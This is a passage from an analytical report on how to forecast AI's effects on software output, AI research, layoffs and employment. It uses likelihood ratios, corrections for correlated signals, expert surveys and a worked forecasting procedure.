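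The extra code then piled up at review, where colleagues normally check a pull request before it joins the product. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but developers mostly reverse changes with obvious faults, and code that is merely hard to maintain can take years to cause trouble.

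He and his colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company set no limit on AI spending and had a lot of new code. Adoption raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated gain was 12% and not statistically significant. Banks and insurers, which run on old software, might see gains closer to 12%.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed software development from the first line of code to the finished product. They matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows activity after developers had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

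| Stage of production | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The comparison developers come from the previous year, so the estimates could include the effects of other changes between the two years. The monthly comparison used by He and colleagues would remove those effects. But such changes would not obviously explain why the gain shrinks at each stage.

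Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, final output is

(½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of code and H is the human effort spent reviewing, testing and releasing it. Both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI doubles A, output rises by 21%. If A rises tenfold, output rises by 26%, and adding more code beyond that would not raise output noticeably unless people also do more or AI takes over some of their work.

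Customer demand is another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found that since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen on three of the four major app marketplaces they studied, and barely risen on the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four. These figures exclude software that companies build for their own use, where AI may have helped more.

Counts of code, tokens or completed tasks show that people are using AI, but they can greatly overstate what customers receive. They are also a poor guide to employment, because a team that writes code several times faster may need more reviewers, at least until AI reviews code well enough for people to trust it.

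### AI developers

The companies that build AI get the newest models first, and their staff know how to use them. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also published an estimate in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

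Anthropic also had a reason to stress automation, since it was preparing to sell shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the company's core business plan as having AI build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to an outside check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how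 METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning in full.

Anthropic's engineers produce 45 times as much code, but its models improve only about twice as fast. The two figures use different baselines, but the contrast resembles the one between lines of code and releases on GitHub.

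Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI deserves less than half of the credit. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

where labour includes the work of AI. To double progress with the same computing, labour would have to grow about 3.5-fold. If computing grows in step with labour, both need only double. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models as the explanation, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the computing used for experiments. The objection is reasonable, though some would credit AI with the extra computing too, if the company bought it only because AI had made its researchers more productive.

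Even with a complete answer, we would learn little about jobs, because Anthropic has hired rapidly throughout. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that its staff grew from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, or about 2.7-fold a year. Anthropic's staff grew only somewhat faster when AI could do much less of the work. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (about 2023) reports that Anthropic had gone from 85 to 300 people within a year and OpenAI from 375 to 770.

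Headcount can rise while automation deepens because the amount of work also grows. If a company's work grows twentyfold and AI comes to do three quarters of it, people still have five times as much to do as before. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and every new customer creates work in sales, support, security and law as well as research. Removing one bottleneck can also make the people at the next one more valuable. If AI writes the code for an experiment in minutes, the company gains more from a researcher who can tell which experiments are worth running.

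Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, but this does not measure automation either. It would also rise if the company sold more of the same product with no change in how its staff work. Data on who the company hires would be more revealing, especially the number of junior engineers hired for each senior one.

Other firms that adopt AI also tend to grow. In its July 2026 tracker, Revelio Labs found that firms that had advertised for AI integrators grew their headcount 27% more than other firms did, although these adopters had already been growing faster. The gain was 31% for senior jobs and 6% for junior ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger, who devised this definition of an adopter, had found that junior jobs fell. The results may differ because Revelio used later data or because the two studies handle the adopters' earlier growth differently. In both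 studies, junior jobs did worse than senior ones, so the seniority mix at adopting firms looks like a more reliable signal than their total headcount.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

The best-known US count of job cuts that employers attribute to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. The firm adds up announced job cuts and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. For 2025, it attributed about 55,000 of 1.2 million announced cuts to AI. But US employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, mostly without an announcement, so the count covers a small and unusual part of all layoffs.

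The reason a company gives for cutting jobs is also unreliable, because AI is a more flattering explanation than over-hiring. Companies that sell AI have a further motive to cite it, since doing so advertises their products. Salesforce, for example, sells AI agents, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that such agents had let the company cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

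Other companies have reasons to keep quiet, since admitting that software replaced people can provoke unions, customers and politicians, and make the remaining staff reluctant to help with the next project. The motives for claiming and for hiding AI layoffs push the reported count in opposite directions, and their strength changes with public opinion and the stock market. The count can therefore rise because AI has become a more acceptable explanation, even if the number of layoffs AI caused is flat.

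Companies sometimes reverse these layoffs. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. It reversed the decision within weeks, after the staff's union challenged it, and admitted it had not properly considered how much work remained. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents, but a year later it began recruiting customer service staff again because quality had suffered. A tally of announcements includes the original cuts but does not subtract the people companies later keep or rehire.

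Government records avoid some of these problems. Under the US WARN Act, most employers with at least 100 workers must give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but federal law does not require them to say whether AI was involved. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers on its form whether automation contributed to the layoff and, if so, what kind. In the first few months, no employer said that it had. This is hard to reconcile with what companies were announcing elsewhere, and it suggests that employers tell regulators something different from what they tell investors.

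Revelio Labs instead compares the number of WARN notices at firms with more and less AI exposure. This method does not rely on the reasons given for layoffs, but other shocks to office work can still look like an effect of AI.

Even an honest and complete count of layoffs would miss reduced hiring, which caused the gap among young workers in payroll records. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 to address this. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired or retrained, and how many vacant posts they had decided not to fill. The figure for unfilled posts would be the most useful but also the hardest to collect, because a manager who never asks for a new post leaves no vacancy to report.

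## How much weight a forecaster should give each signal

How much weight a signal deserves depends on what the forecaster is trying to predict. The number of job vacancies would help in forecasting job losses, but would hardly help in forecasting what the next model will be able to do.

To forecast capability, a forecaster should give the most weight to benchmarks and trials with real work, such as Epoch AI's tests on its own recurring tasks, less to evidence from inside AI developers, and almost none to payrolls. For deployment, measures of volume should count most: tokens, AI spending per employee and customers' spending on cloud AI services. Benchmarks are useful here mainly as an upper limit. For job losses, the main evidence is hiring rates, postings and payrolls by age and occupation, while usage data help to judge whether AI is a likely cause. Exposure scores help with all three forecasts,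 mainly by showing which occupations to compare.

In the table, the delay is the usual time between a change and the first published figures that could reflect it.

| Signal | What it may lead | Usual delay | Main bias | Is its direction ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Deployment, by an unknown interval | Days to weeks | Mostly self-contained tasks | Not for capability; yes for jobs |
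| Exposure scores | AI use by occupation | Often years, because researchers rarely update them | Overlap with office work in general | Yes for jobs |
| Vendors' usage logs | Wider use of AI for the same tasks | Six weeks to several months | One company's customers | Yes, because a task's share can fall while its use grows |
| Census adoption survey | Actual adoption, by about six months (firms' plans only) | Weeks | Question wording | Not for adoption; yes for jobs |
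| Payments and tokens | Changes in hiring | Days to weeks | Technology-heavy customers, changing prices | Not for tokens; partly for spending |
| AI builders' capex | Capacity for AI use, by months or years | About a month after each quarter | Investors' expectations | Yes for jobs |
| Job postings | Headcount, by months | Days | Business cycle, staff turnover, ads that lead to no hire | Yes |
| Payrolls by age and occupation | Wider job losses, if AI affects the young first | About six weeks | Unrepresentative firms, weak graduate hiring | Yes |
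| Call centres and other early-automating work | Similar changes elsewhere, though the evidence is thin | Weeks to months | Offshoring, work that is unusually easy to check | Yes |

Economists disagree about whether AI will raise or lower employment. In July 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) surveyed 120 economists and other labour-market experts. Of those who answered the question, 52% expected AI to be a drag on US employment over the next year, 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected no effect. Software development ranked high among both the occupations they expected to lose the most jobs to AI and those they expected to gain the most, although nobody named the same occupation for both. A fall in programmers' employment would therefore fit some respondents' expectations and contradict others', and forecasters who haven't decided which direction to expect can treat either a rise or a fall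 as a sign of AI.

### Updating with likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. To estimate it, forecasters have to state what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

Suppose the hypothesis is fast diffusion, meaning that the Census Bureau's figure for AI adoption among US firms reaches 50% by the end of 2028. The figure was 25% at the start of November 2026, and another two years at the past year's pace would take it to only about 42%. A forecaster might start with a 30% probability of fast diffusion. This and the other probabilities in the example are illustrative.

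The calculation uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 30% probability of fast diffusion means odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Suppose a signal has a 60% chance of appearing if diffusion is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is 2, so when the signal appears, the odds rise to 0.86 and the probability to 46%.

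It is also evidence if postings hold up. The chance of that is 40% if diffusion is fast and 70% if it is slow, a ratio of 0.57, which lowers the probability of fast diffusion to 20%. A forecaster who raises an estimate when postings fall, but doesn't lower it when they hold up, will drift towards believing in fast diffusion whatever the actual pace.

Forecasters usually have to judge for themselves how likely a signal would be if diffusion were fast and if it were slow, but past data can help. For example, Revelio's gap in job postings between the occupations most and least exposed to AI has moved much faster than AI use could have. Large swings in this series must therefore be fairly common whether diffusion is fast or slow, so a forecaster should give a single swing a likelihood ratio close to 1.

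### Signals that share their errors

If five independent signals each have a likelihood ratio of 2, their combined ratio is 2⁵ = 32, which raises the probability of fast diffusion from 30% to 93%. Multiplying the ratios this way would be a serious mistake if the signals share their errors.

A common correction estimates how many independent signals a group is worth. For n signals whose errors all correlate with one another at ρ,

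effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Five signals with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent signals. The combined ratio is 2 to the power of 1.5, or about 2.8, which raises the probability to about 54%, instead of the 93% that five independent signals would give.

A forecaster usually gains more from a new kind of evidence than from a sixth study of job postings. At a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of signals of the same kind are worth only about 1.7 independent signals (1 / 0.6), and could raise the probability from 54% to no more than about 58%. One additional signal with independent errors and a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise it from 54% to 70%.

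The correction is approximate because it assumes that all the signals are equally strong and that every pair has the same correlation. The correlation must be between the signals' errors, so it should reflect two signals rising together because of a recession, but not because both respond to AI. The histories are too short to estimate this correlation precisely, so it makes sense to try several values. In this example, a correlation of 0.3 gives 67% and one of 0.8 gives 49%.

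There are three main reasons to expect a high correlation among labour-market signals:

- **Exposure scores.** Many studies sort occupations by the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* or by measures based on Claude's logs, so a slump in office work can mislead all of them at once.
- **Data suppliers.** The Federal Reserve studies of postings all use Lightcast, and both American studies of AI-adopting firms take their headcounts from Revelio. A gap in one supplier's coverage can affect several results that look separate.
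- **The business cycle.** Higher interest rates can reduce postings, hiring and young workers' employment together.

### Why employment is weak evidence about capability

Unchanged employment is weak evidence against highly capable AI, because firms may take years to reorganise around it, and cheaper products may bring in more customers. Falling employment is also weak evidence for highly capable AI, because recessions and other shocks can cause it. Better data can make a fall much more informative, but they add little when employment is unchanged.

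In an illustrative example, a forecaster starts with a 30% prior that AI is highly capable over a two-year period. Ordinary causes have a 10% chance of noticeably reducing employment in that period. AI has an additional 5% chance of doing so if it is highly capable and a 1% chance if it is not.

| Observation | Chance if AI is highly capable | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of highly capable AI |
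|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment does not fall | 85% | 89% | 0.96 | 29% |
| Employment falls, cause unknown | 15% | 11% | 1.4 | 37% |
| Employment falls, and the forecaster can rule out ordinary causes | 5% | 1% | 5 | 68% |

Ruling out other causes raises the ratio for a fall in employment from 1.4 to 5. A forecaster can't strengthen the evidence from steady employment to a similar degree, because even proof that AI had caused no fall would give a ratio of 95/99, or about 0.96.

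This asymmetry weakens over time. Suppose that over ten years, highly capable AI would have a 60% chance of reducing employment, and less capable AI a 5% chance. Proof that AI had caused no fall would have a likelihood ratio of 0.42 and would lower the probability of highly capable AI from 30% to 15%. The faster firms adapt, the sooner steady employment becomes informative. One forecaster on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* notes that US employment of photographic process workers took five years, from 2010 to 2015, to fall by half, even though the technology behind the job was nearly obsolete.

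*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives rough real-world likelihoods from a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. Respondents made separate forecasts of the US economy for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but respondents knew that regulation or integration could still delay its use.

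| Economists' median forecast for 2030 | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | 61.5% | 59.3% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 24.2% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 2.3% | 7.4% |

Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. For the rapid scenario, a chart in the paper gives 59.1% instead of 59.3%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which led the research, also gives 59.1%.

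The difference in participation is only 2.2 percentage points. During the pandemic, participation fell by 3.2 points in two months, from 63.3% to 60.1%. The economists were also very unsure about participation within each scenario. Karger and colleagues calculate that 96.8% of the variance in the economists' forecasts for 2030 lies within scenarios rather than between them.

The forecasts imply a standard deviation of about four percentage points within each scenario. If forecasts for both scenarios follow a bell curve with that spread, a participation rate of 59.3% is only about 1.2 times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. Observing that rate would raise a 14% probability of rapid progress, the economists' average, to about 16%.

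The survey may understate the effect, because its participation forecast is for the start of 2030, while its scenarios describe AI at the end of that year. But the same calculation for 2050 also gives a ratio of about 1.2, because the gap between the scenarios grows to 4.2 points by then and the uncertainty within each one grows too.

The forecasts for AI-assisted work and electricity use are about three times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Both probably distinguish the scenarios better than participation does, though how much better depends on how widely each series could vary within a scenario. Electricity use, like capex, reflects model training as well as deployment.

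One reasonable objection to discounting weak deployment is that a model able to learn a job the way a new employee does would need much less integration, so slow uptake is a sign that a model lacks something important. A December 2025 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) argued that AI has had limited value to firms outside coding because models lack capabilities, not because diffusion is slow. This argument is good for models that could replace a whole employee with little effort, but weaker for models that excel at particular tasks, because firms still have to fit those models into their existing processes.

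### What forecasters expect

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, gave slow AI progress a 39% probability on average, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Their median forecast for labor force participation in 2030, with no scenario specified, was 61.0%, compared with 62.6% at the start of 2025. They expected much better AI but only modest economic change, and their most common reason was that new technologies take a long time to spread.

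These forecasts may lean towards past trends because the survey displayed historical data prominently. Some people may also expect faster progress than even the rapid scenario describes. Another panel, surveyed in February 2026, gave rapid progress a higher probability but made similar economic forecasts.

According to a survey by Karger and colleagues, economists disagree much more about what a given level of AI would do to the economy than about how good AI will get. The researcher Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite. The survey's evidence is not conclusive, because two economists could both accept its rapid scenario but imagine different AI systems, such as ones with better or worse robots. If the finding is right, better employment data could considerably reduce economists' disagreement about jobs, even though such data are poor evidence of AI capability.

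Metaculus, a forecasting website, publishes crowd forecasts of US employment relative to 2025. The latest medians are +1% for 2027, −0.5% for 2030 and −4% for 2035. Official projections, which Metaculus treats as a baseline with little or no AI, show growth of about 3% over the decade. On that basis, the crowd expects about 7% fewer jobs in 2035 than there would be without advanced AI.

Metaculus says its community forecasts have a good record, but these questions run longer than most of its others, so that record is less reassuring here. Its forecasters also consider more than exposure scores. Teaching has high scores, but they expect only a mild decline in teaching jobs because schools and parents will want a person in the classroom. They also expect robots to start displacing warehouse workers by 2035, even though those workers have low scores.

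The crowd's forecasts could also reflect a possible recession. To check for this, Metaculus has asked for employment forecasts if GDP grows and, separately, if AI benchmarks stagnate, but it has not yet published the comparison. If the crowd still expects job losses when the economy grows, but not when AI stagnates, it will be much clearer that AI accounts for the forecast decline.

Other groups are less certain or more optimistic. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of US economists on whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over ten years. Almost two thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed, and fewer than 10% agreed. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), based on more than 1,500 large employers, forecasts an increase of 89 million jobs by 2032.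 That forecast covers many countries and causes besides AI, so it can be right even if AI reduces employment in the United States.

Forecasts of capability rely on very different evidence. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published on 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He bases this mainly on the speed of AI's progress in mathematics and signs that AI is accelerating AI research, not on payrolls or job postings. The signs of faster research do include some deployment data. At OpenAI, for example, the heaviest 10% of AI users among its researchers went from about $1,000 of coding-agent use a day to over $7,000 within one summer.

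AI's performance in mathematics is appropriate evidence for what Patel is forecasting, because it directly shows what AI can do. The inference from mathematics to every other field is weaker, because proofs are unusually easy to check. Patel argues that AI research is also easy to check, and that automating it would improve AI at everything else. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still holds that today's models lack learning abilities and that this limits their productivity. Patel's change of mind is therefore about how soon AI will overcome its limits, so slow deployment today is weak evidence against it.

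In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, gives the explosion more than 50%. They disagree mainly over whether AI can keep making AI research much more productive without more computing power. A measurement of how much faster research gets with fixed computing power would be directly relevant to that question, while a monthly jobs report has almost no bearing on it.

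Erdil's forecast has also moved. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) gave a median of about 20 years, or roughly 2045, for the full automation of remote work. The new date is about five years earlier, even though its target, full automation, is at least as demanding.

A forecaster could accept Patel's view of capability and still expect US employment in 2030 to be close to today's. The economists' median forecast for unemployment that year was only 6%, even assuming rapid AI progress.

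### Finding more informative questions

Forecasters tend to follow the data already available, which may not be the most useful. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find better indicators. They asked 21 experts and three skilled forecasters to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change their estimate of a distant outcome. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much each answer would change their view of the outcome.

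They ranked the questions by value of information, which takes account of both the size of the update and the chance of making it. A simplified version uses the average change in probability. Take two invented indicators and a 30% prior on fast diffusion:

| Indicator | Chance it happens | Probability of fast diffusion if it happens | If it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A major bank replaces half its staff with AI within a year | 2% | 80% | 29% | 2 points |
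| Firms' AI spending per employee doubles within a year | 40% | 45% | 20% | 12 points |

The spending figure is more worth watching than the bank's decision, even though the decision would be bigger news, because the figure will probably change the forecast whichever way it turns out.

McCaslin and colleagues found that, among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten of the popular ones. A question about one economic measure, revenue from deep learning (the technique behind modern AI), ranked third.

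The final outcome in that study was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, so the ranking may not apply to forecasts of deployment or jobs. The ratings came from only eight people, who made some of them very quickly, and people may not change their minds as much as they predict. The popular questions were not designed as indicators. The interviews and question-writing took a lot of work, which McCaslin and colleagues suggest could be reduced by using shorter interviews and one or two questions from each.

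Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) turned four of the best questions into conditional pairs. Forecasters give one probability for the final outcome if the indicator event happens and another if it doesn't. They could use the same format for AI and work, for example by estimating employment in 2030 if young workers' hiring rates recover in 2027 and again if they don't. If the two estimates are almost identical, the hiring rate deserves little weight in forecasting 2030 employment.

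### A forecasting procedure

A forecaster can combine these ideas in five steps:

1. **Name the target.** Choose a source, a date and a threshold, and decide how to handle changes in definition. For the Census example, the forecast should specify that "Super Intelligence" counts as AI. Write down a starting probability, based on the recent trend, before looking at other signals.
2. **Fix in advance what would count as evidence.** For each signal, set a threshold and estimate the chance of reaching it if diffusion is fast and if it is slow. This prevents the forecaster from deciding afterwards that whatever happened was a sign of AI.
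3. **Use data as first published.** Save a dated copy of each figure before later revisions replace it.
4. **Group correlated signals.** Put series that share an exposure score, a supplier or an obvious outside cause in the same group, and treat the group as little more than one signal.
5. **Score the forecasts.** Record every update with its date and reason, then compare it with the outcome.

An illustrative plan for the Census target, again with a 30% starting probability, might look like this:

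| Group | Evidence by June 2027 | Chance if diffusion is fast | Chance if slow | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' plans | At least 35% of firms expect to use AI within six months | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Payments | Ramp's median customer spends at least twice October 2026's $16.32 per employee | 50% | 25% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Labour market | The employment gap for young workers widens by three points in a year | 40% | 32% | 1.25 | 0.88 |

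The labour-market group has ratios close to 1 because the forecast is about adoption, and the gap has several other possible causes. The group would deserve much more weight in a forecast of entry-level jobs.

If firms' plans and payments both pass their thresholds but the employment gap does not, the probability rises to 69%. This figure assumes the groups are independent, but a strong economy could raise both firms' plans and their spending. If the errors in those two groups have a correlation of 0.3, their combined ratio falls from 6 to about 4 and the probability is 60%. If none of the three passes its threshold, the probability falls to 11%.

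A simple way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better. If events of a certain kind happen 54% of the time, a forecaster who always says 54% averages about 0.25. A forecaster who counts correlated signals as independent and says 93% averages 0.40, which is worse than always saying 50%.

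A single result shows little about a forecaster's skill, and forecasts for 2028 or 2030 take too long to check. Forecasters can get feedback sooner by also making short-term forecasts, such as for the next Census round or the next quarter's job postings. In July, for example, the economists surveyed by Indeed Hiring Lab expected unemployment of about 4.4% at the end of 2026, and the official rate for November was 4.03%. One such miss could be bad luck, but the survey is quarterly, so a consistent bias would show within a few years.

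The forecaster should also score a simple rule that extends the recent trend and ignores all the signals. If a group of signals does not improve on that rule over a few dozen forecasts, the forecaster should move that group's likelihood ratios closer to 1.
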